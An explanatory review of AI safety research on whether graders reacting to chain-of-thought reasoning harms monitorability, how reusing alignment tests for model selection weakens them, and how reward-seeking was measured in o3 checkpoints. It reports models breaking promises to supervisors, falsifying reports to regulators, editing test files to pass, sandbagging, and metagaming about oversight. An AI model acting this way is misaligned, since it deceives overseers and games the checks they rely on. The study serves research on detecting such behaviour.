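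As a second line of evidence, OpenAI's monitorability score for the trained models stayed fairly level over the affected stages of training, and did not change when the company reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines this score as the monitor's sensitivity (the share of problem cases it catches) multiplied by its specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves alone). A monitor that catches 80% of the problem cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero.

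Only the comparison of graders directly tests whether they responded to the reasoning. An unchanged monitorability score could mean that the graders ignored the reasoning, that they responded too weakly to change the model, or that they changed something that barely affects the score. Suppose a model stops mentioning a topic that appeared in 0.1% of the problem cases, and the monitor therefore misses all of those cases. The monitor's sensitivity falls from 80% to 79.9% at worst, and the score falls from 0.72 to about 0.719.

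Redwood Research considers the two results together moderately strong evidence that the training did not affect monitorability. The results rule out a huge and obvious effect, which had been plausible beforehand. Redwood's reviewer wrote that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still saw about a 3% chance that the grading had made the models stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things.

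### How large an effect could remain

The review's main objection is that comparing the graders sets only a loose upper limit on how much they respond to the reasoning, while the training run was very large. Redwood supposes that two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree about 3% of trajectories because their prompts differ. If scores are pass or fail, and seeing the reasoning independently changed another 1% of them, the disagreement would rise only to about 3.9%. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree that much with a different pair of prompts. Scoring more trajectories with the same two prompts wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

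There is also reason to expect a language model that can read the reasoning to respond to it somewhat. The reasoning may show whether a correct answer came from a sound argument or a guess, which is useful for a grader told to judge quality. It is no use for a grader that only has to compare the answer with a stored solution. But instructions don't guarantee that a language model will ignore irrelevant text, and its earlier training may have given it habits that the developer never checked. A very small effect is therefore more plausible than none. Redwood similarly argues that ruling out an effect of 1% still leaves a notable probability of an effect of around 0.1%.

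The review describes two ways the grader might have responded without OpenAI noticing. It might have reacted strongly to a rare statement about power-seeking goals, or shifted the score by one point on a ten-point scale in 1% of the trajectories it graded. The last column uses Redwood's guess that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens.

| Hypothetical reaction | Share of the affected grader's trajectories | Share of all trajectories | Tokens affected |
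|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reaction to a rare statement | 0.1% | 0.0015% | 150 million |
| Occasional shift of one point | 1% | 0.015% | 1.5 billion |

The review gives the product of 1.5% and 0.1% as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 trajectories per million. The printed figure is correct for the occasional shift, since 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Redwood uses that larger figure to argue that even a tiny fraction of this run might exceed the amount of training in almost all research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The argument is weaker for the rare statement because the fraction is ten times smaller.

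OpenAI had a partial answer to the argument about scale. In several of its experiments, varying amounts of reinforcement learning failed to change properties of the reasoning such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than the training of any of the released models did. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but expects other properties to change at different speeds. For example, how often a model mentions something rare might respond differently from how confident it sounds.

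How much this should reassure an outsider also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. OpenAI staff told Redwood a reaction to the rare statement was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. If OpenAI's unexplained claims are correct, the effect was probably minimal. Redwood says the evidence would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

Even if the graders responded measurably, that might not be the main influence on these models' reasoning. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models. The training of those models can be traced back through older models to some that had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Redwood thinks this inheritance could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

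### How a weak signal adds up

Redwood Research estimates that a signal's influence on training is proportional to its share of the reward's standard deviation. If reading the reasoning contributes 1/10,000 of the standard deviation, training on N trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories in which reading the reasoning contributes all of it.

The covariance formula shows where this rule comes from. Write the reward as R = T + s, where s is the change in the score caused by reading the reasoning and T is everything else. Covariances add, so the average update has two parts:

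Cov(R, ∇log π) = Cov(T, ∇log π) + Cov(s, ∇log π).

If the update rule also divides by the reward's standard deviation, σ_R, the part due to s becomes

Cov(s, ∇log π) / σ_R = (σ_s / σ_R) × [Cov(s, ∇log π) / σ_s].

The expression in square brackets is the average update in a run where s is the whole reward. Each trajectory in the real run therefore contributes σ_s / σ_R times as much, and the contributions add up as long as the steps are small and the policy hasn't changed much.

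This estimate has no direct experimental support, and Redwood says only that it knows of no strong evidence against it. One reason it could fail is the rest of the reward. If a habit of reasoning helps the model find right answers, T rewards that habit, and a tiny penalty from the grader won't remove it however long training lasts. The estimate is more plausible for habits that don't affect the rest of the reward.

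It also describes only the average change. Random variation in the updates moves the policy too, by an amount that grows with √N. Even if the grader's response matched the habit perfectly, a steady push of 1/10,000 would equal this variation only after about 10,000², or 100 million, trajectories. At an average of 100,000 tokens each, that is ten trillion tokens, so on these rough figures such a weak signal would begin to stand out in a run of about that size.

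The ratio of standard deviations can be much larger than the share of trajectories that the grader scored differently. Suppose half of all trajectories earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, so that σ_R is 0.5, and reading the reasoning shifts the score by a full point in 15 trajectories per million. Then σ_s is √0.000015, or about 0.0039, and σ_s / σ_R is about 0.8%. The share is only 0.0015%, so using it in the linear estimate would give a result about 500 times too small. For such a rare, strong reaction, a count is easier to interpret, such as 1,500 reactions in 100 million trajectories.

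### The measurement that would settle it

Redwood Research asks for the average difference between the rewards given by graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of reward over training. Both kinds of grader should use several differently worded prompts, so that the wording doesn't hide the effect of access. If a grader's average score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across wordings, then with one prompt on each side, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.028 from wording alone. Using 16 prompts on each side reduces that to 0.007.

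OpenAI could calculate this without training another model by rescoring stored trajectories, much as in the test that changes a single signal. It would also need to report how widely the differences vary, because the linear estimate uses that variation. Anthropic could make the same comparison for its preference models.

By the linear estimate, 100 million trajectories would be equivalent to only 100 if access supplied one millionth of the reward's standard deviation, and to a million if it supplied 1%. OpenAI's published comparison of graders does not distinguish between these possibilities.

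Outsiders may soon be able to check whether graders respond to what they can see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four independent assessors, who can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data as their work requires. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to publish a report on training incentives. This access could be enough to compare the graders. But OpenAI may ask the assessors to redact confidential information, and it treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. If that figure is left out, readers could learn how strongly the graders responded but not how much training that response added up to.

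## Does a signal kept out of training stay out of selection?

A developer can keep a test away from every grader and still use the results to decide which model to release. The developer then responds to the test even though the training algorithm doesn't, just as OpenAI's choice of a GPT-4o update depended on trials with users. A held-out test is useful only if its result can stop a release. People disagree about whether using a test to choose among finished models spoils it as badly as training on it does.

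### Rejecting a model or retraining it

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that choosing does much less harm. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his example. A developer has a list of training methods, most of them bad. A method picked at random produces an aligned model, one with the goals its developer intended, only 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. The table shows what happens to 1,000 models produced this way.

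| What the developer does | Aligned models accepted | Misaligned models accepted | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every model | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Accepts only the models that pass | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Trains every model until it passes | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Discarding models that fail the test raises the chance that an accepted model is aligned to 50%, but it takes between five and six training runs per accepted model (1/0.18). Adding a penalty for failing the test makes every model pass, but may not change the share of models that are aligned.

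The last row depends on MacDermott's assumption that every misaligned model that fails the test is close to a misaligned model that passes, so that a small change to its parameters is enough to get it through. If the test consists of questions about the model's intentions, for example, the model might only need to learn reassuring answers. Gradient descent works in small steps and would probably find this change before the much larger one that gives the model different goals.

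Suppose the penalty turns a fraction f of the 810 failing misaligned models into aligned ones and teaches the rest only to pass. The share of aligned models is then (100 + 810f) / 1,000, which reaches 50% when f is about 0.49. Training against the test is therefore the better policy if it repairs more than about half of the models that fail, and it takes only one run. MacDermott's 10% assumes that f is zero. This seems plausible for a short questionnaire, but less so for a test that follows a model through thousands of varied tasks, where behaving well may be the easiest way to pass.

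However, a developer who is wrong about f won't find out from the test. Once all 1,000 models pass, the developer can no longer use the result to tell which of them are aligned.

Rejecting models that fail a test doesn't help much if good models are very rare or the test is weak. In MacDermott's harder case, 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Passing seven such tests would multiply the odds by 2⁷ and bring the chance to 56%, but only if misaligned models that pass one test are no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the next.

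### Trying again after a failure

A developer may discard nineteen models that fail a test and release the twentieth, which passes. If each model is an independent draw from the same list, the number of attempts doesn't change the chance that the released model is aligned. The chance that the first pass comes at attempt k and the model is aligned is 0.82^(k−1) × 0.09. The chance that it comes at attempt k and the model is misaligned is the same, so the released model has a 50% chance of being aligned, whatever k is.

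Real attempts are less independent than this, because the same people usually design them and bring the same misconceptions to each. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that alignment is fairly easy, so that 19% of models are aligned, or very hard, so that 1% are. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But after ten failures the hard case is much more likely, and a model that passes at the eleventh attempt has only a 25% chance of being aligned. The test is as accurate as before, but the failures are evidence that the list was probably worse than the developer thought.

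The test gets worse when developers adjust their methods based on what passed. For example, the aligned models from three methods might all pass 90% of the time.

| Method | Models that are aligned | Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 63% | 14% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 34% | 79% |

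Method B might include a lot of text about how well-behaved models answer tests. A developer who compares the methods by pass rate will choose B, although C produces three times as many aligned models. No gradient came from the test, but the developer has become an outer optimiser, like the population-based training that found cooperation where REINFORCE alone did not. The developer selects on the pass rate, which rises both when more models are aligned and when misaligned models become harder to catch.

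Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled this kind of selection over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value. Models that score well leave more copies. In one version, Eicher drew 10% of the initial beliefs from a cluster that typically scores well but does harm, and by the end about 32% of the beliefs in the population scored well and had negative value. Comparing these two figures overstates the growth, because some initial beliefs from other clusters also scored well and had negative value, so the starting share was above 10%.

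In a simpler version of the simulation, changing how strongly the test affected reproduction barely changed the final share of harmful beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%. The share depended far more on the correlation between test score and true value, falling from 35% at zero correlation to 0% at perfect correlation. In the most elaborate version, harmful beliefs became significantly rarer without a loss in test scores only when Eicher combined evaluators that improved over time, tests that adapted to the population, and random mutations in the models' beliefs. These are toy models with invented beliefs, so they illustrate how selection could entrench harmful beliefs that a test misses, but not how often it does.

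### How fast a reused test set loses its value

Reusing a test can make it unreliable even if it measures the right thing, because it has a limited number of questions and some candidates will do well on them by luck. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how quickly this can happen in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 numerical attributes and a label of +1 or −1, all chosen at random, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%.

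The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data. As a precaution, the analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation has the same sign in the held-out data and is at least one standard deviation from zero in both sets. A simple rule then adds up 500 of the remaining attributes, flipping the sign of those with negative correlations, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. This rule predicted over 63% of the held-out labels correctly.

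The 13 points come from adding up many small chance correlations. An attribute has a 32% chance of a large enough correlation in the training data by luck, and then a 16% chance of one in the same direction in the held-out data, so about 500 of the 10,000 attributes survive. Their held-out correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.0153, which is too small to matter individually. But adding up 500 of them shifts the total by 500 × 0.0153 = 7.6 in the right direction, against random variation of √500 = 22.4. A normally distributed total with that shift has the right sign 63% of the time.

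The analyst used the held-out data only to accept or reject candidates, never to fit anything. The problem arose when the analyst combined the accepted candidates into a new one and tested it on the same data.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares testing candidates chosen in advance with testing candidates that may each depend on earlier results. For 100 candidates chosen in advance, about 10,400 test questions are enough to measure every candidate's accuracy to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all the results together. For 10,000 candidates, about 16,100 are enough, because the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each candidate may depend on earlier results, the cautious approach is to use fresh questions every time, so a hundred times as many candidates need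 at least a hundred times as many questions. In some cases, the usual practice of reporting plain averages on one test set cannot do much better.

The loss also depends on how much each result reveals. Suppose a bad model has a one in a million chance of passing a test by luck. Ten "pass" or "fail" results can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, each of which could lead the developer to submit a different model next. The chance that this next model is bad and passes by luck is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After twenty results, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer provides any guarantee.

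A developer who stops at the first pass is in a much better position. Every earlier result was a failure, so only one sequence of results could have come before that pass, and each new model still has a one in a million chance of passing by luck. This supports MacDermott's distinction, provided that the developer learns only whether the model passed. The developer learns more from a percentage score, and much more from a list of the questions the model got wrong. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that the test set needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria a benchmark reports.

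Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm that limits what a developer learns from the held-out data. It compares a candidate's score on the training data with its held-out score. If the two are close, the algorithm reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. In the simulation above, this stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data.

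These results all concern luck with particular questions. They do not protect against method B, whose misaligned models would pass a fresh set of similar questions just as easily.

### Why reused tests have lasted better than expected

The overfitting that Dwork and colleagues analysed has been rarer in practice than their worst cases suggest. In 2014 they cited Kaggle's data-analysis competitions as clear evidence of it. Contestants repeatedly submit models to be scored on one test set, and the organisers use another for the final scores. But a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, described in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

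Recht and colleagues tried the same check on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for years to compare models. They built new test sets by following the original procedures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that scores generally fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. If reusing the old test had caused the fall, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had more time to adapt to that test.

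There are several possible explanations. New models often make the same mistakes as earlier ones, so testing another reveals little more about the test set. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. Developers also tend to act only on clear improvements, which limits how much they learn from small random differences.

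The evidence is less reassuring for language models, because test questions can get into their training data unintentionally. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have had only the first stage of training, can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from public tests. Counting answers to the leaked questions as wrong lowers some models' scores substantially and changes the ranking.

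ImageNet and Kaggle also differ from alignment tests in what they measure. The label "dog" on an image of a dog stays correct however many models have classified it. A model that passes an alignment test, however, may have the right goals or may have learned what the test checks for. The good record of image benchmarks therefore shows that luck is a smaller problem than the theory allows, but gives little evidence about whether developers will end up choosing methods like B.

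### Ordinary training already uses similar signals

A common reply to MacDermott is that no alignment test is really separate from training. Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, points out that all training rewards some proxy for what developers want. For example, when human or AI judges reward answers that look honest, they already push the model towards passing most tests of honesty. The 10% of models that are aligned in MacDermott's example would have been trained on many such proxies, so leaving out one more would be arbitrary.

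*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that whether developers trained on a test is partly a matter of degree, which depends on how far the test's mistakes coincide with those of the signals used in training. Suppose training leaves 10% of models aligned and 90% misaligned, and all of them satisfy the judges used in training. A held-out test passes 90% of the aligned models. If it also passes 10% of the misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the test resembles the judges so closely that it passes 80% of the misaligned models, that chance is only 11%, even though no grader used the test during training.

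Training can also change a held-out signal indirectly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can make reasoning text look safer while the bad behaviour remains.

Nanda's own example of a partly independent test uses probes, small classifiers that detect some property from a network's internal activity. He thinks developers who train a model against one fixed probe can probably still train a new probe afterwards and use it as a test. If they retrain the probe every 100 steps, the model may lose any internal representation of the property that a probe could find. Bronson Schoen, in the same exchange, worries that companies will assume a method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. He argues they should train against internal activity only if they also have a held-out detector they can trust.

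The reply is right that the boundary is blurred, and it also explains why training on good proxies can be worthwhile. If training on a proxy raises the share of aligned models enough, the developer gains more than they lose by spoiling a test. But developers still have reason to keep some tests out of training. The difference between 50% and 11% comes entirely from how similar the test is to the training signals, so developers should reserve the tests that resemble those signals least.

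### How to tell whether a test is still independent

The easiest evidence to collect is a record of how the test has been used: who saw the results, in how much detail, and what they changed afterwards. A test that has produced three pass-or-fail results has given engineers less to select on than one they consult every week. The record should also cover accidental routes into training, such as those that exposed reasoning text to Anthropic's and OpenAI's graders. It can rule out a test's independence but can't prove it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, once the results on one are known, using that set only for development.

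Fresh questions show whether developers have adapted to the old ones. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 old questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3.5 percentage points on 1,000 new ones of equal difficulty. Detecting a true gap of 2 points with 80% power takes about 6,300 questions in each set. A difference in difficulty can also easily be mistaken for adaptation. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that models improved more on the benchmarks that had guided the choice of data for a Korean training dataset than on unseen ones. The paper attributes part of this difference to the unseen benchmarks being harder, and the models improved on both.

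If writing new questions is too expensive, a developer can split the existing ones, using one part to choose a model and the other to measure it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeating the split many times. This corrects for the chosen model having scored well by luck, but only if nobody has already adapted to the whole set.

To check whether a test still catches misaligned models, a developer needs models known to be misaligned. They can deliberately give models a hidden fault, put them through the company's current training methods, and count how many the test detects. If the test once caught 90% of them and now catches 40%, misaligned models pass as often as they do under method B, and a model that passes has a 14% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. With 100 faulty models, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, so a fall this large would be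 clear.

A similar experiment could measure how far two detectors overlap. Researchers would train faulty models against one detector, pick out those that still have the fault, and check how much less often a second detector catches them. If its detection rate hardly changes, the second detector is a good candidate to keep in reserve. Both experiments are limited because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

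## Does the trained model respond to the reward process itself?

A model can pass a test that developers never used in training if it has learned to work out what graders look for. Whether it has learned this is separate from what its training algorithm responds to. REINFORCE and GRPO are designed to respond to rewards, but the trained model may have no concept of a reward. The video game agent that ran past the coin, for example, had simply learned to run to the right.

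### What counts as reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Grader" here also covers programs that score evaluations and monitors that watch a model in use. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, change the model's beliefs about the grader and measure how much its behaviour changes. This applies the counterfactual definition of responsiveness to the trained policy instead of the optimiser.

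A model can earn a high reward without responding to the reward process itself. In a boat-racing game, one agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It exploited its reward without being aware that it was scored, so the definition excludes it. Højmark and colleagues contrast such cases with a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

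### Changing what a model believes

The easiest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, as in that example. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want. The researchers told GPT-5.5, which has had safety training, that graders preferred one coding style and another authority preferred the opposite. When they put this in the user's message, the model favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. When they added a one-line label naming the task "subtle_bug", the model instead favoured users over the grader by 5 points and OpenAI's leadership over the grader by 9.

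Højmark and colleagues therefore change the belief through finetuning, which is further training of an existing model.

1. They choose a feature of computer code that has two forms, neither of them better. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
2. They describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as users, prefers loops. A language model expands each half of the description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers.
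3. They finetune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preference, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A negative gap means the model follows what users want over what graders reward. The documents describe what graders reward and what people want, but leave out how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the behaviour it read about.

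### Why one belief would not be enough

If the documents covered only the grader's preference for comprehensions, and the model then used more of them, it might be seeking reward. But it might also have inferred that users want comprehensions too, or it might use them more just because it read thousands of documents about them.

The researchers ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

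To see how the contrast helps, suppose that believing the grader rewards comprehensions raises their rate by g, believing users want them raises it by u, and the opposite beliefs lower it by the same amounts. If the rate is otherwise b, the two copies use comprehensions at rates of b + g − u and b − g + u, a gap of 2(g − u). The effect of reading about comprehensions is part of b, so it cancels out. If the copies were given only beliefs about the grader, a model that assumed users want whatever the grader rewards would show a gap of 2(g + u), which can be large even if g is zero.

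The gap measures how much more influence the grader has than the other authority. A gap of zero could mean that neither influences the model or that both influence it equally.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused stage of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional European law. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six authority pairs, three coding features and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

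Averaged over all tasks, the grader's lead over each of the other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and the law stayed near zero or changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's lead was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that its lead over users had grown was only 17%.

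The gap depends on g − u, so it could also grow because users lost influence. If users, leadership and the law had all lost influence equally, the gaps between them would also have stayed flat. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the models almost never mentioned the fictional law in their reasoning, so it had little influence to lose.

The gap may also have grown because later checkpoints remembered the documents better. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly, but later ones brought up the documents' claims more often while working. On ten of the task sets, the share of the longest reasoning texts that mentioned these claims rose from about 1% to 11%. The average gap still grew when Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest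 checkpoint's answers on any of those ten sets.

Recall may still belong in the measurement, though. The models brought up the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, and a readiness to think about graders is arguably part of reward-seeking.

### Honesty that depended on the grader

A preference for one coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with documents about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both were then given a programming task that required a certain tool, but they could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

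| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

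After finetuning on documents saying that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint broke its promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before finetuning. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. This would make sense if the checkpoint already acted on the assumption that graders reward finished tasks. However, both sets of documents also drew attention to honesty, and the researchers suspect that this is why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after finetuning on either set.

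### Checks on models with known habits

Nobody knows, independently of this method, how much o3's checkpoints sought reward, so the researchers also tried it on models whose habits they knew more about. They finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model did. The researchers attribute this to its training, which had to overcome an existing preference for the grader.

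These models are a fairly easy test because their training data contained reasoning that openly stated the aim of pleasing one authority. Redwood Research supplied two models that are a harder test. It had trained them by reinforcement learning to pass programming tests by any means, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The table shows the grader's average lead over the three other authorities for these two models, measured on comprehensions in short Python problems.

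| Model | Grader gap in the original | Grader gap after training to exploit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The measurement is consistent with Redwood's earlier observation that its version of gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than its version of Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more openly. But the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little relevance to Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. The change within each model is therefore more informative than the difference between the two.

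### Models that reason about graders

Other evidence comes from what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines the same stage of o3's training. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as a hidden test that might run later.

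Metagaming became more common during the capabilities training, in evaluations of alignment and of engineering skill. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because in the task about falsifying records, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one evaluation, this reasoning increased over training when OpenAI told the model that a high score would prevent its deployment, but not when a low score would prevent it.

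Safety training reduced metagaming in some evaluations but not in others.

| Evaluation | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

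OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the second row means that the model now acts well for good reasons or that it has stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample.

Anthropic has also looked for grader awareness inside its models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of it in the network's activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is closer to a causal test than reading the model's reasoning, because the researchers intervened on the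 representation and measured the effect.

Metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. The two kinds of evidence about o3 also don't fully agree. On evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both wrote about satisfying a grader in 30 to 32% of attempts. The grader's lead grew over training with finetuned beliefs, but not consistently when the researchers stated the conflict in the prompt.

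Højmark and colleagues think that metagaming distorts the results of prompts, because a model's behaviour is hard to interpret when it suspects a test. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink any effect of a prompt. Both explanations are plausible. But the researchers expected reward-seeking to grow, and they trust the finetuning method over prompts partly because it found this growth. A third method that relied on neither prompts nor finetuned beliefs would help.

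### Whether reward has become the goal

These results are consistent with Turner's claim that reward *need not* become a model's goal, since a single training run cannot show that it must. But they seem to weaken his expectation that it usually won't, because by the late stages of o3's capabilities training, the model's beliefs about the grader had a large effect on whether it kept a promise. Paul Christiano's objection to Turner predicts this, because a policy that works out what will earn a reward tends to score higher.

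Turner's standard for a reward optimiser requires more than a positive grader gap. The model must reliably choose reward over completing the task. The coding features can't show this, because a program works equally well with either style. The nearest case is the late checkpoint that believed the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed. It avoided breaking its promise in 91% of attempts, even though this meant not completing the task. But the early checkpoint also avoided breaking its promise in 76% of attempts, and a model may keep a promise for reasons unrelated to reward.

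The gap is also weak evidence about motive. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it so that training won't change some other goal. Either motive would produce the same behaviour while a grader is present.

More innocently, the model may treat the grader as the best evidence of what its developers want. An employee who hears executives praise honesty but sees bonuses go to whoever sells most may conclude that the company really wants sales. Documents about the leadership's wishes rule this out only if the model takes them at face value. Such a model would still be unsafe with a faulty grader, but better evidence of its developers' intentions might correct its behaviour.

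### What a test on released models would need

The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, already favoured the grader by 33 points on comprehensions. Outsiders would need the company's help to finetune copies of models whose weights are private. It would be most useful to compare the same model before and after safety training, because the o3 results stop before that stage. The metagaming figures show that safety training could reduce the gap, leave it unchanged or increase it.

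A small gap on a new model would be hard to interpret, because it might only mean that the finetuning had failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training methods many times before the results became reliable. Testers could check for this by training another copy of the model to please its grader and confirming that the method detects the difference.

Comparing the copies would also require enough data. With rates near 50%, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points with 300 answers from each copy and about 4 with 1,000. Finetuning adds variation too. When the researchers repeated one finetuning run five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by up to 4 points, even though any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

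Later checkpoints might side with the grader only because graders have more to do with programming than executives or lawmakers do. The researchers suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not done so. To learn about the model's motives, testers could add documents describing conversations that nobody scores or monitors, and check whether the model is less honest in them.

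Finally, the model must believe the documents. Højmark and colleagues used language models to scan about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion, then read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one answer in which a model wondered whether the planted information was a distraction. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. More capable models may also be better at recognising planted claims, so testers would have to repeat this check on each new model.
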